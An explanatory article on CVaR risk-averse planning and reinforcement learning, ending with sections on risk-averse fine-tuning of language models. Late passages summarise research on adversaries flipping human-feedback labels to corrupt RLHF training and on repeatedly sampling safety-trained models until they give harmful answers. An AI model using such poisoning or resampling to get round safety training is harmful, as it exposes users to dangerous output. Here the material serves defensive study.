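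Suppose the tie is broken in favour of the main road. The true worst case for a robot on the main road has $q=1$, which means a risk level of 1 at A. But at level 1 the rule is to take the shortcut, so the recursion never evaluates the main road there and misses the worst case of 110. Breaking the tie in favour of the shortcut doesn't help, because the shortcut's worst case has $q=0.4$, and at level 0.4 the rule is to take the main road.

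Godbout and Durand prove that this conflict is the general cause. The recursion gives a policy's true CVaR if and only if one can assign a risk level to every point of every path such that three conditions hold at once: the levels reproduce a worst distribution over paths, the changed probabilities sum to 1 at each step, and the policy's rule gives the actions that the robot actually takes. A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, so the recursion evaluates it correctly.

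Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy can't always be optimal for every α, whichever algorithm is used to find it. In the second example of Hau and colleagues, plans for α = 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a risk level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and current risk level can't choose a different action for each plan, so it can't be optimal for all three. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend a separate policy for each target level. They still consider risk levels practical because a range from 0 to 1 is easy to cover with a grid, but nobody has yet shown how to repair the method in general.

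### Keeping track of the cost instead

An older method avoids the problem. Muni and colleagues credit it to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who published it in 2011, and Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample doesn't affect it. It starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is a minimum over a number η. (This η is a cost, not the adversary's budget.) The planner can swap that minimum with the one over policies:

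$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed η, the inner problem is to minimise the expected excess over an allowance of η. Let $b$ be the part of the allowance that is left. Then

$$W_t(s,b) = \min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c(s,a)\big), \qquad W_T(s,b)=\max(-b,0).$$

This is ordinary dynamic programming with one extra number in the state. The final step is to find the η that minimises $\eta + W_0(s_0,\eta)/\alpha$.

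For the two junctions at level 50%, the total is η plus the lower excess at A plus the excess at B.

| Allowance η | Excess at A, main road | Excess at A, shortcut | Excess at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 140 |
| 90 | 20 | 28 | 10 | 120 |
| 100 | 10 | 24 | 0 | 110 |
| 110 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| 120 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 120 |

The main road gives the lowest total, 110, and is the correct choice. With an allowance of 60 the shortcut would be better, so the planner has to find the right η as well as the right action. Because the best policy changes with η, the total can have several local minima, and a search that stops at the first one may miss the lowest.

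The resulting policy can look odd partway through a trip. Suppose delays have used up the robot's whole allowance by the time it reaches junction A. Every further second now adds fully to the excess, so the robot minimises its average time and takes the shortcut, which averages 70 seconds. With 110 seconds left, it would take the main road. A planner starting afresh at A with the same α of 50% would take the main road whatever the delay, because the shortcut's CVaR is 130 seconds. Researchers call this conflict between the original plan and a fresh one time inconsistency. Someone who wants a robot to stay cautious after a bad start may therefore prefer to apply CVaR at every step, despite its pessimism.

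To follow this plan, the robot only has to record its own costs, whereas a plan for at most $D$ deviations requires it to recognise when the model has gone wrong. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a deterministic rule on the enlarged state is enough, so the robot doesn't need to choose actions at random. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also includes the accumulated cost in the state, for a wider family of static risk measures.

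*CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) studies when to stop a process that gives its only reward when it is stopped, as when someone chooses the day to sell an asset. No reward accumulates before then, so for a fixed η the best decision depends only on the time and the current state. The objective is still static CVaR, and the paper notes that applying CVaR at every step would generally change it.

### Charging the excess as it arises

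The drawback of cost tracking is the extra number, which is continuous and has a range that depends on how large the total cost can become, whereas a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. The recursion also assigns no cost until the end of the trip, so a system that learns by trial and error gets no signal along the way about which action caused the excess.

The original method also has a problem with discounted tasks that have no fixed end. Each update multiplies the next state's value by the discount factor γ and adds no cost, so values that start at zero everywhere stay at zero. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution. The method does converge to the right answer, but only if the starting guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions, which is hard to guarantee when a neural network represents the values.

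Their remedy is to charge the excess when it arises. Suppose the allowance is 20 minutes and the three legs of a trip take 12, 10 and 7 minutes. The total is 29, so the original method charges 9 at the end. The new method charges 0 after the first leg, 2 after the second, which takes the total to 22, and 7 after the third. In symbols, and without discounting, a step that costs $c$ when the remaining allowance is $b$ incurs a charge of

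$$\max(c-b,\,0) - \max(-b,\,0).$$

These charges add up along a path to the final excess, apart from a term that depends only on the starting allowance, so the best policy is unchanged. With discounting, the values are now bounded, and repeated updates converge to the correct solution from any bounded starting guess.

A computer still has to divide the allowance into a grid. Muni and colleagues round it down in one calculation and up in another, which gives limits on either side of the true optimum. Each limit is within

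$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\alpha}$$

of the optimal CVaR, where Δ is the grid spacing. For γ = 0.95 and α = 5%, that is 380 times the spacing, so a strong guarantee for rare outcomes needs a very fine grid.

They tested the method on a small simulated map, where a robot was penalised 1 per move and 10 for entering a crater. They compared a version that knows the transition probabilities with one that learns from experience, using 5,000 values of the allowance. As α fell from 100% to 1%, the robot took longer routes and entered fewer craters, and for small α both versions had a better CVaR than the policy with the best average. The two versions' results were close except for α between 50% and 60%, where the best route switches from a short corridor to a longer, safer path. The experiments used tables of values, so they don't show how well the method works with neural networks.

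A single run covered every α. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand's result, because α affects only the robot's starting allowance and plays no part in the inner problem. Two plans with different α can therefore share their next action if they reach the same state with the same allowance left.

### When the nominal model is itself uncertain

So far the nominal model has defined which trips belong to the worst fraction α. If that model is uncertain, a planner may want a policy whose CVaR is low under every plausible model. For a single random outcome there is a simple formula. Suppose the true probabilities can be up to $K$ times the nominal ones. The adversary in the dual form can then multiply them by up to 1/α again, so the two caps combine to $K/\alpha$, and

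$$\max_{\text{models}}\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha/K}(C).$$

For the ten trip times used earlier, the CVaR at level 40% is 16.75 minutes. If any trip could be up to twice as likely as in the records, the worst-case CVaR at level 40% equals the recorded CVaR at level 20%, which is 25 minutes.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) applies this formula to MDPs, but it puts the cap $K$ on each transition, and the formula can fail under that kind of cap. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average. If every toss of the coin can be up to twice as likely to land heads, all three tosses can be certain heads, so the worst average is 3. The formula gives the CVaR at level 50%, which is only 2.25.

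The formula holds if $K$ limits the likelihood ratio of the whole path. A cap of $K$ per step allows a ratio of up to $K^T$ over $T$ steps, so the CVaR at level $\alpha/K^T$ is an upper bound, though it can be far too high. With an error of 3% per step ($K = 1.03$), the factor is about 19 over 100 steps, which lowers a level of 5% to 0.26%. Ni and Lai also propose an algorithm for caps that differ between states and actions, but it uses the recursion over risk levels that Hau and colleagues had refuted.

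Cost tracking offers a sounder way to handle errors at each step. For a fixed allowance, the planner replaces the nominal probabilities in the recursion with the worst ones in the uncertainty set:

$$W_t(s,b) = \min_a\;\max_{p\in U_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,W_{t+1}\big(s',\,b-c(s,a)\big).$$

This gives the exact worst-case CVaR if the set is rectangular and convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and the adversary can react to what has happened so far. Because the set is convex, the answer is the same whether the planner chooses η before or after the adversary chooses the probabilities. For the three tosses with α = 1, the recursion correctly gives 3. But rectangularity brings back the pessimism that static CVaR avoids.

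## What happens when reinforcement learning optimises CVaR?

Dynamic programming for static CVaR needs a value for every combination of state and remaining allowance, which is infeasible for a robot that steers by camera. A reinforcement learning agent instead improves its policy by trial and error. It runs some episodes, observes the total cost $C$ of each, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of its policy, usually a neural network, to make low-cost episodes more likely. To optimise CVaR, it has to estimate from those episodes how a small change in $\theta$ would affect the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes.

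### A gradient from the worst episodes

In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) found a formula for this estimate by differentiating the average over the tail. A shorter derivation starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression for CVaR as the minimum over η of $\eta + \frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]$.

1. Fix η. The parameters affect the expectation only through the probability $P_\theta$ of each episode. Since $\nabla P_\theta = P_\theta\nabla\log P_\theta$, the gradient of the expectation is $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)\,\nabla\log P_\theta]$.
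2. $P_\theta$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The latter don't depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla\log P_\theta = \sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, and the agent never needs to know them.
3. The best η is the VaR, $v$, which also moves when $\theta$ changes. At a minimum the derivative with respect to η is zero, so this movement has no first-order effect.

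The result is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(C-v,0)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

In practice, the agent runs $N$ episodes, uses the αN-th highest cost as an estimate of $v$, and averages over the sample. Suppose it runs 100 trips at α = 5%, and the five slowest take 60, 45, 40, 35 and 30 minutes. The threshold is then 30 minutes, and each of these trips is weighted by how far it exceeds that, which gives weights of 30, 15, 10, 5 and 0. The fifth trip only sets the threshold, and the other 95 have no weight.

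The threshold must be subtracted from the costs because the terms $\nabla\log P_\theta$ don't average to zero over the tail. They do over all episodes, so an agent minimising an ordinary average can subtract any constant. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary method to the worst episodes, without subtracting the threshold, can give an arbitrarily large error. Their estimate is biased because the sampled threshold is slightly off, but the bias shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. With suitable step sizes and growing batches, the method converges to a local optimum if the costs vary smoothly.

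In one experiment, researchers trained two agents to play Tetris, one to maximise its average score and the other to maximise CVaR at the 5% level, using 1,000 games per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once scored 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so a player could gain by waiting for a big clearance, at the risk of a high stack. The CVaR agent had a lower average score than the other agent but did better in its worst 5% of games. It was less likely to build deep one-column gaps, which help only if the right piece arrives.

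### Agents that never learn from success

When α = 1% and each update uses 200 games, the tail contains two games, and one of them only sets the threshold. Tamar and colleagues more than doubled the speed of learning in this case by using importance sampling, which draws bad games more often and gives them less weight to compensate.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) identifies a second problem, called blindness to success. In the paper's Guarded Maze, an agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching a target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. A longer path avoids the guard. The average deduction on the short path is only 6.4 points. But the worst 5% of trips on that path are the worst quarter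 of those with a guard, and their average deduction is $32\ln 4 + 32$, or about 76 points.

An agent that took the short path would therefore score below −60 on average in its worst 5% of episodes. An agent that wandered and never arrived would score −32, which is better by this measure. The long path is better still, with a score of at least −16 on every successful trip. During training with the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%. In most updates, all the worst episodes scored exactly −32.

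Then learning stops altogether. If every episode in the tail has the same cost, each one equals the threshold, so all the weights are zero. The policy stays as it was and the next batch looks the same. Suppose a share β of episodes, larger than α, has the same worst result. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the probability of escaping within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

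With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 episodes per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is about one in 80 million. A larger batch doesn't help, because it makes a tail without these episodes even less likely.

### Practising in harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two remedies. The first starts training with α = 100%, the ordinary average, and lowers α steadily to the target over the first 80% of training, so that early on the agent also learns from its successes. The second makes difficult conditions more common, in three steps.

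1. Run a fifth of each batch under the original conditions and the rest under the current, harder ones.
2. Find the conditions that prevailed in the worst episodes, and make them more common in the next batch.
3. Weight each episode by how likely its conditions were originally, relative to the distribution that produced them.

If guards appear in 40% of the harder episodes instead of 20%, an episode with a guard has a weight of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and one without has a weight of 0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33. The sampler is meant to approximate the distribution that the adversary chooses in the dual form of CVaR. Drawing episodes exactly from that distribution would reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its former value. In practice the reduction is smaller, because the sampler controls only some of the randomness.

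In the maze, the agent learned the long path only when training combined harder conditions with the changing α. With harder conditions alone, it still failed to learn from its successes, and with the changing α alone, it learned the short path.

In a driving test at α = 1%, the agent had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without a collision. The combined method reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28%. The standard CVaR gradient did worse than training on the average, even when measured by CVaR. In a third test, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. The standard CVaR agent always kept eight servers running, while the combined method kept five and added more when demand jumped.

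The method requires control over at least some of the training conditions. A developer usually has this control in a simulator, and can sometimes get it on real roads by choosing when and where to drive.

### Using the other 95 episodes

Other remedies don't need that control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a policy trained to maximise average return with an adjustable one. The first policy can learn from all the episodes, so less has to be learned from the CVaR gradient. This suits tasks that require caution in only a few states, such as driving along a road with one dangerous junction.

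*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but stops rewarding results beyond a certain point. In terms of costs, the agent minimises the average of $\max(C,\eta)$. For the ten trip times used earlier, with η = 10, every trip shorter than 10 minutes counts as 10, and the average is 13. If η is the VaR of a CVaR-optimal policy, any policy that minimises this average also minimises CVaR.

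1. Since $\max(C,\eta) = \eta + \max(C-\eta,0)$, such a policy also minimises $\eta+\frac1\alpha\mathbb{E}[\max(C-\eta,0)]$. By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, this quantity is never below the policy's own CVaR.
2. For the best CVaR policy, the quantity equals the lowest possible CVaR. The minimising policy can't have a higher value, so its CVaR is also the lowest possible.

This adapts the cost-tracking plan from dynamic programming to trial-and-error learning. Mead and colleagues divide the capped total among the steps as Muni and colleagues do, so the agent gets feedback during the episode.

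For a given threshold, the capped cost differs from the cost in the formula of Tamar and colleagues only by a constant, so the expected gradients are the same apart from the factor α, and the advantage must come from elsewhere. The agent can use all its episodes to learn the value of each state, which makes the gradient less noisy. The threshold also doesn't have to be the current policy's VaR. In the maze, an agent that mostly wanders has a VaR of 32, and with that threshold success and failure both count as 32. With η = 30, a success counts as 30, so the agent can learn from the difference.

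The right η is unknown at the start, so Mead and colleagues gradually move η towards the current policy's VaR, keeping it slightly below the cost of doing nothing. If the best policy's VaR is above that limit, the guarantee no longer applies.

In one betting game tested by Mead and colleagues, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything each time gives the highest average, 268 tokens, but the player loses everything 74% of the time, so the strategy's CVaR at level 20% is a total loss. They report that capping consistently improved on earlier methods in betting, navigation and maze tasks.

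### Learning from quantiles

CVaR at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses this to add a term that has the same value as CVaR, which provides a second gradient without changing the objective. VaR, unlike CVaR, has a valid recursion over risk levels, so an agent can learn about it from every step of every episode.

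1. A network estimates the VaRs of the remaining cost from each state, at many levels.
2. For each episode, the agent draws a level at random between 0 and α. The VaR at that level is its target.
3. After each step, it subtracts the cost so far and updates the level. Suppose the target is 20 minutes at level 10%, and the first leg takes 12. If the remaining trip exceeds 8 minutes with probability 30%, the new level is 30%.
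4. In the simplest version, an action at level β scores +β if the cost then stays within the target and −(1−β) if it doesn't. At level 10% these scores are +0.1 and −0.9, so they average zero when the cost exceeds the target exactly 10% of the time.

Luo and Delage compared the methods on three tasks, with only 20 episodes per update and ten training runs for each method. In each task they added random rewards to one region, so a cautious agent should stay out of it. One square of their maze, for example, has an average reward of −1, but the worst tenth of its rewards average about −54. The table also includes a method that predicts whether an episode will end in the tail and reweights the episode's rewards accordingly.

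| Method | Maze, α = 10% | Moon landing, α = 20% | Balancing a pole, α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CVaR gradient | learned no reasonable policy | slow | slow but cautious |
| Predicting the tail | early progress, then failure | learned no reasonable policy | high return, not reliably cautious |
| Mixing | not tested | slightly better than standard | faster than standard |
| Return capping | high return, cautious in some runs | high return, not reliably cautious | high return, not reliably cautious |
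| With quantile gradient | high return, cautious | high return, cautious | high return, cautious |

The results favour the new method, but its inventors ran the comparison and implemented return capping with a simpler learning algorithm than Mead and colleagues had used. The inventors also leave open whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start. A developer can reduce the weight of the extra term to zero during training, which restores the guarantees of the standard gradient.

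*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) optimises a different objective, the CVaR of the cost of a single step once the system has reached a steady state. This suits a factory that runs indefinitely and wants few expensive days. However, the measure doesn't depend on whether the expensive days come together. Ten breakdowns in a row can have the same long-run CVaR as ten spread over a year, but could bankrupt a firm that static CVaR over a month would have protected. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, the method came closer on average to the best CVaR than an earlier method did, though its convergence guarantee is only local.

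### Do these agents cope better with change?

Tamar, Greenberg, Luo and their colleagues tested how well an agent does in the worst episodes of the environment it trained for. Their tests show whether the optimisation works, but not whether the agent is robust to a changed environment. Chow and colleagues did test this, using maps with moved obstacles, and the cautious policy did much better there, but they computed that policy from a known model.

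The dual form predicts which changes a CVaR-trained agent should withstand. In the driving test, the leader brakes hard with probability 0.2% at each of 20 decisions. If a new leader does so with probability 2%, and the other actions become less likely in proportion, an episode with one hard brake becomes 7 times as likely, one with two becomes 72 times as likely, and one with three becomes 734 times as likely. CVaR at level 1% allows an episode's probability to rise by a factor of up to 100, so it covers all but the 0.7% of new episodes with three or more hard brakes. The agent's average cost with the new leader should therefore be no higher than its old CVaR, unless those few episodes have extremely high costs. CVaR does not cover events that had probability zero in training, such as the leader suddenly reversing or the guard in the maze moving to the long path.

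A developer can cover more environments by training the agent in many at once. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) describes EPOpt, a 2016 method by Rajeswaran and colleagues that trains an agent on an ensemble of simulated models and uses CVaR to make the updates risk-averse. If a model supplies at least a fraction α of the episodes, the agent's average loss in that model is at most the CVaR over the whole ensemble, as with groups of patients. This protection carries over to the real world only to the extent that one of the models, or a mixture of them, resembles it.

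### Fine-tuning language models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the original. Because training aims for a high average reward, many good answers can make up for a rare terrible one.

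In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues replaced the average with CVaR. They trained GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on three text generation tasks, using prompts that varied in negativity or toxicity. They report that the models responded more carefully to toxic prompts and did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. Greenberg and colleagues' combined method had likewise improved the average compared with the standard CVaR gradient, but in Tetris its gain in the tail came with a lower average.

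As Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, write the objective, it applies CVaR to the answers for each prompt and then takes an ordinary average over prompts:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big], \qquad Y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the penalty and CVaR is the average over the lowest fraction α of rewards. This protects against bad luck in the model's own choice of words. For example, a user who asks for 20 answers and keeps the worst makes no answer more than 20 times as likely, so the average reward of that worst answer is at least the CVaR at level 5%. But the objective gives no extra weight to difficult prompts. If a model always earns 1 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, and half the prompts are hard, the objective is 0.5 at every α. A shift towards hard prompts would lower the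 average reward without any warning from this CVaR.

The right α depends on the use, since a medical assistant needs more caution than a tool for writing fiction. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input. A small network predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. At α = 5%, each answer that scores above the threshold pushes it up by one unit and each answer that scores below pushes it down by 19, so it settles where 5% of answers fall below it. Using α to control a mixture of several sets of changes to the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating α in the prompt. In tests with Pythia 70M, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the single model performed about as well as models trained separately for each α.

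Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of harm instead of choosing one α. They build on Safe RLHF, which trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm and limits the average harm. They aim for stochastic dominance, meaning that the new model's harm should be no greater than the original model's at every quantile. Since CVaR is an average of quantiles, CVaR would then not increase at any level.

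Exact dominance is hard to enforce, so the training constraint uses

$$\int_0^1\max\big(Q_{\text{old}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the harm at quantile $q$. This adds up the improvements and ignores any quantiles that get worse. Suppose the old model's harm is 1 on four answers out of five and 10 on the fifth, while the new model's is 0 on four and 12 on the fifth. The integral is 0.8, which looks like progress, but the CVaR at level 20% has risen from 10 to 12. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance. They also propose giving more weight to the worst quantiles. With all the weight on the worst fifth, the integral in this example would be 0.

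The model was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. It was less harmful than a model trained with Safe RLHF and about as helpful. It was also less harmful on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. These requests come from a different source than the training data, so they test whether the improvement holds when the data changes, but they don't show how the model would fare against requests written specifically to defeat it.

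### Wrong scores and flipped labels

In all this work, the "worst" answers are the ones a learned model scores worst. If the reward model gives a dangerous answer a good score, that answer is not in the tail and CVaR does nothing to prevent it. If the model wrongly gives a harmless answer a very low score, CVaR magnifies the mistake, as it does with mislabelled examples in classification.

Someone may also corrupt the human feedback on purpose. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* analyses an agent that gets one comparison per episode, where an adversary can flip at most $C$ of the $K$ answers. By the dual form, CVaR can multiply the weight of an episode by up to 1/α, and an error in that episode's reward with it. The paper bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. Up to smaller terms, the bound is proportional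 to

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\left(\sqrt{\frac K\alpha}+\frac C\alpha\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how clearly people's choices reflect differences in reward. Going from the ordinary average to α = 5% multiplies the first term by about 4.5 and the term for flipped answers by 20. These are upper limits, so the actual damage may be smaller.

The paper's algorithm gives less weight to comparisons the agent has little information about, because a single flipped answer has the most influence there. This reduced regret under all four attacks in the paper's experiments. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a strong assumption when the reward measures the quality of a text.

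### Harms too rare to sample

A model may give a disastrous answer once in 10,000 tries. Such answers make up only 0.2% of the worst 5%, so they barely affect CVaR at that level unless their scores are extremely low. Lowering α to 0.01% would make CVaR depend only on these answers, but training would then need tens of thousands of answers per prompt to include a few of them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces it, which happens less often as the model improves. They address this by training a second language model to produce answers that have a low reward but are still fairly likely under the first. The first model then learns to make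 those answers less likely.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2 complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so they could compute the exact probability of an offensive word. With ordinary training, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. Training with the second model kept lowering it and gave almost the same average reward, though each update takes about twice as many samples. They also report a better trade-off between average reward and bad answers in larger experiments, and more resistance to attacks.

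Even measuring such rare harms is difficult. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. They first took each model's most predictable answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 answers per request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, as scored by another model.

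| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate these small probabilities from fewer answers. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, collect answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and each is 5,000 times as likely as in the original. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one harmful answer. In their tests, the method matched the results of sampling directly from the original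 model with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Rewording a request, even without intent to deceive, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording poorly predicts how a model will behave in use. Angell and colleagues instead fit a statistical model of extremes to the estimates for many requests and use it to predict the average and worst harm on new ones. These predictions depend on the new requests resembling the old ones, and an attacker can choose requests that don't.
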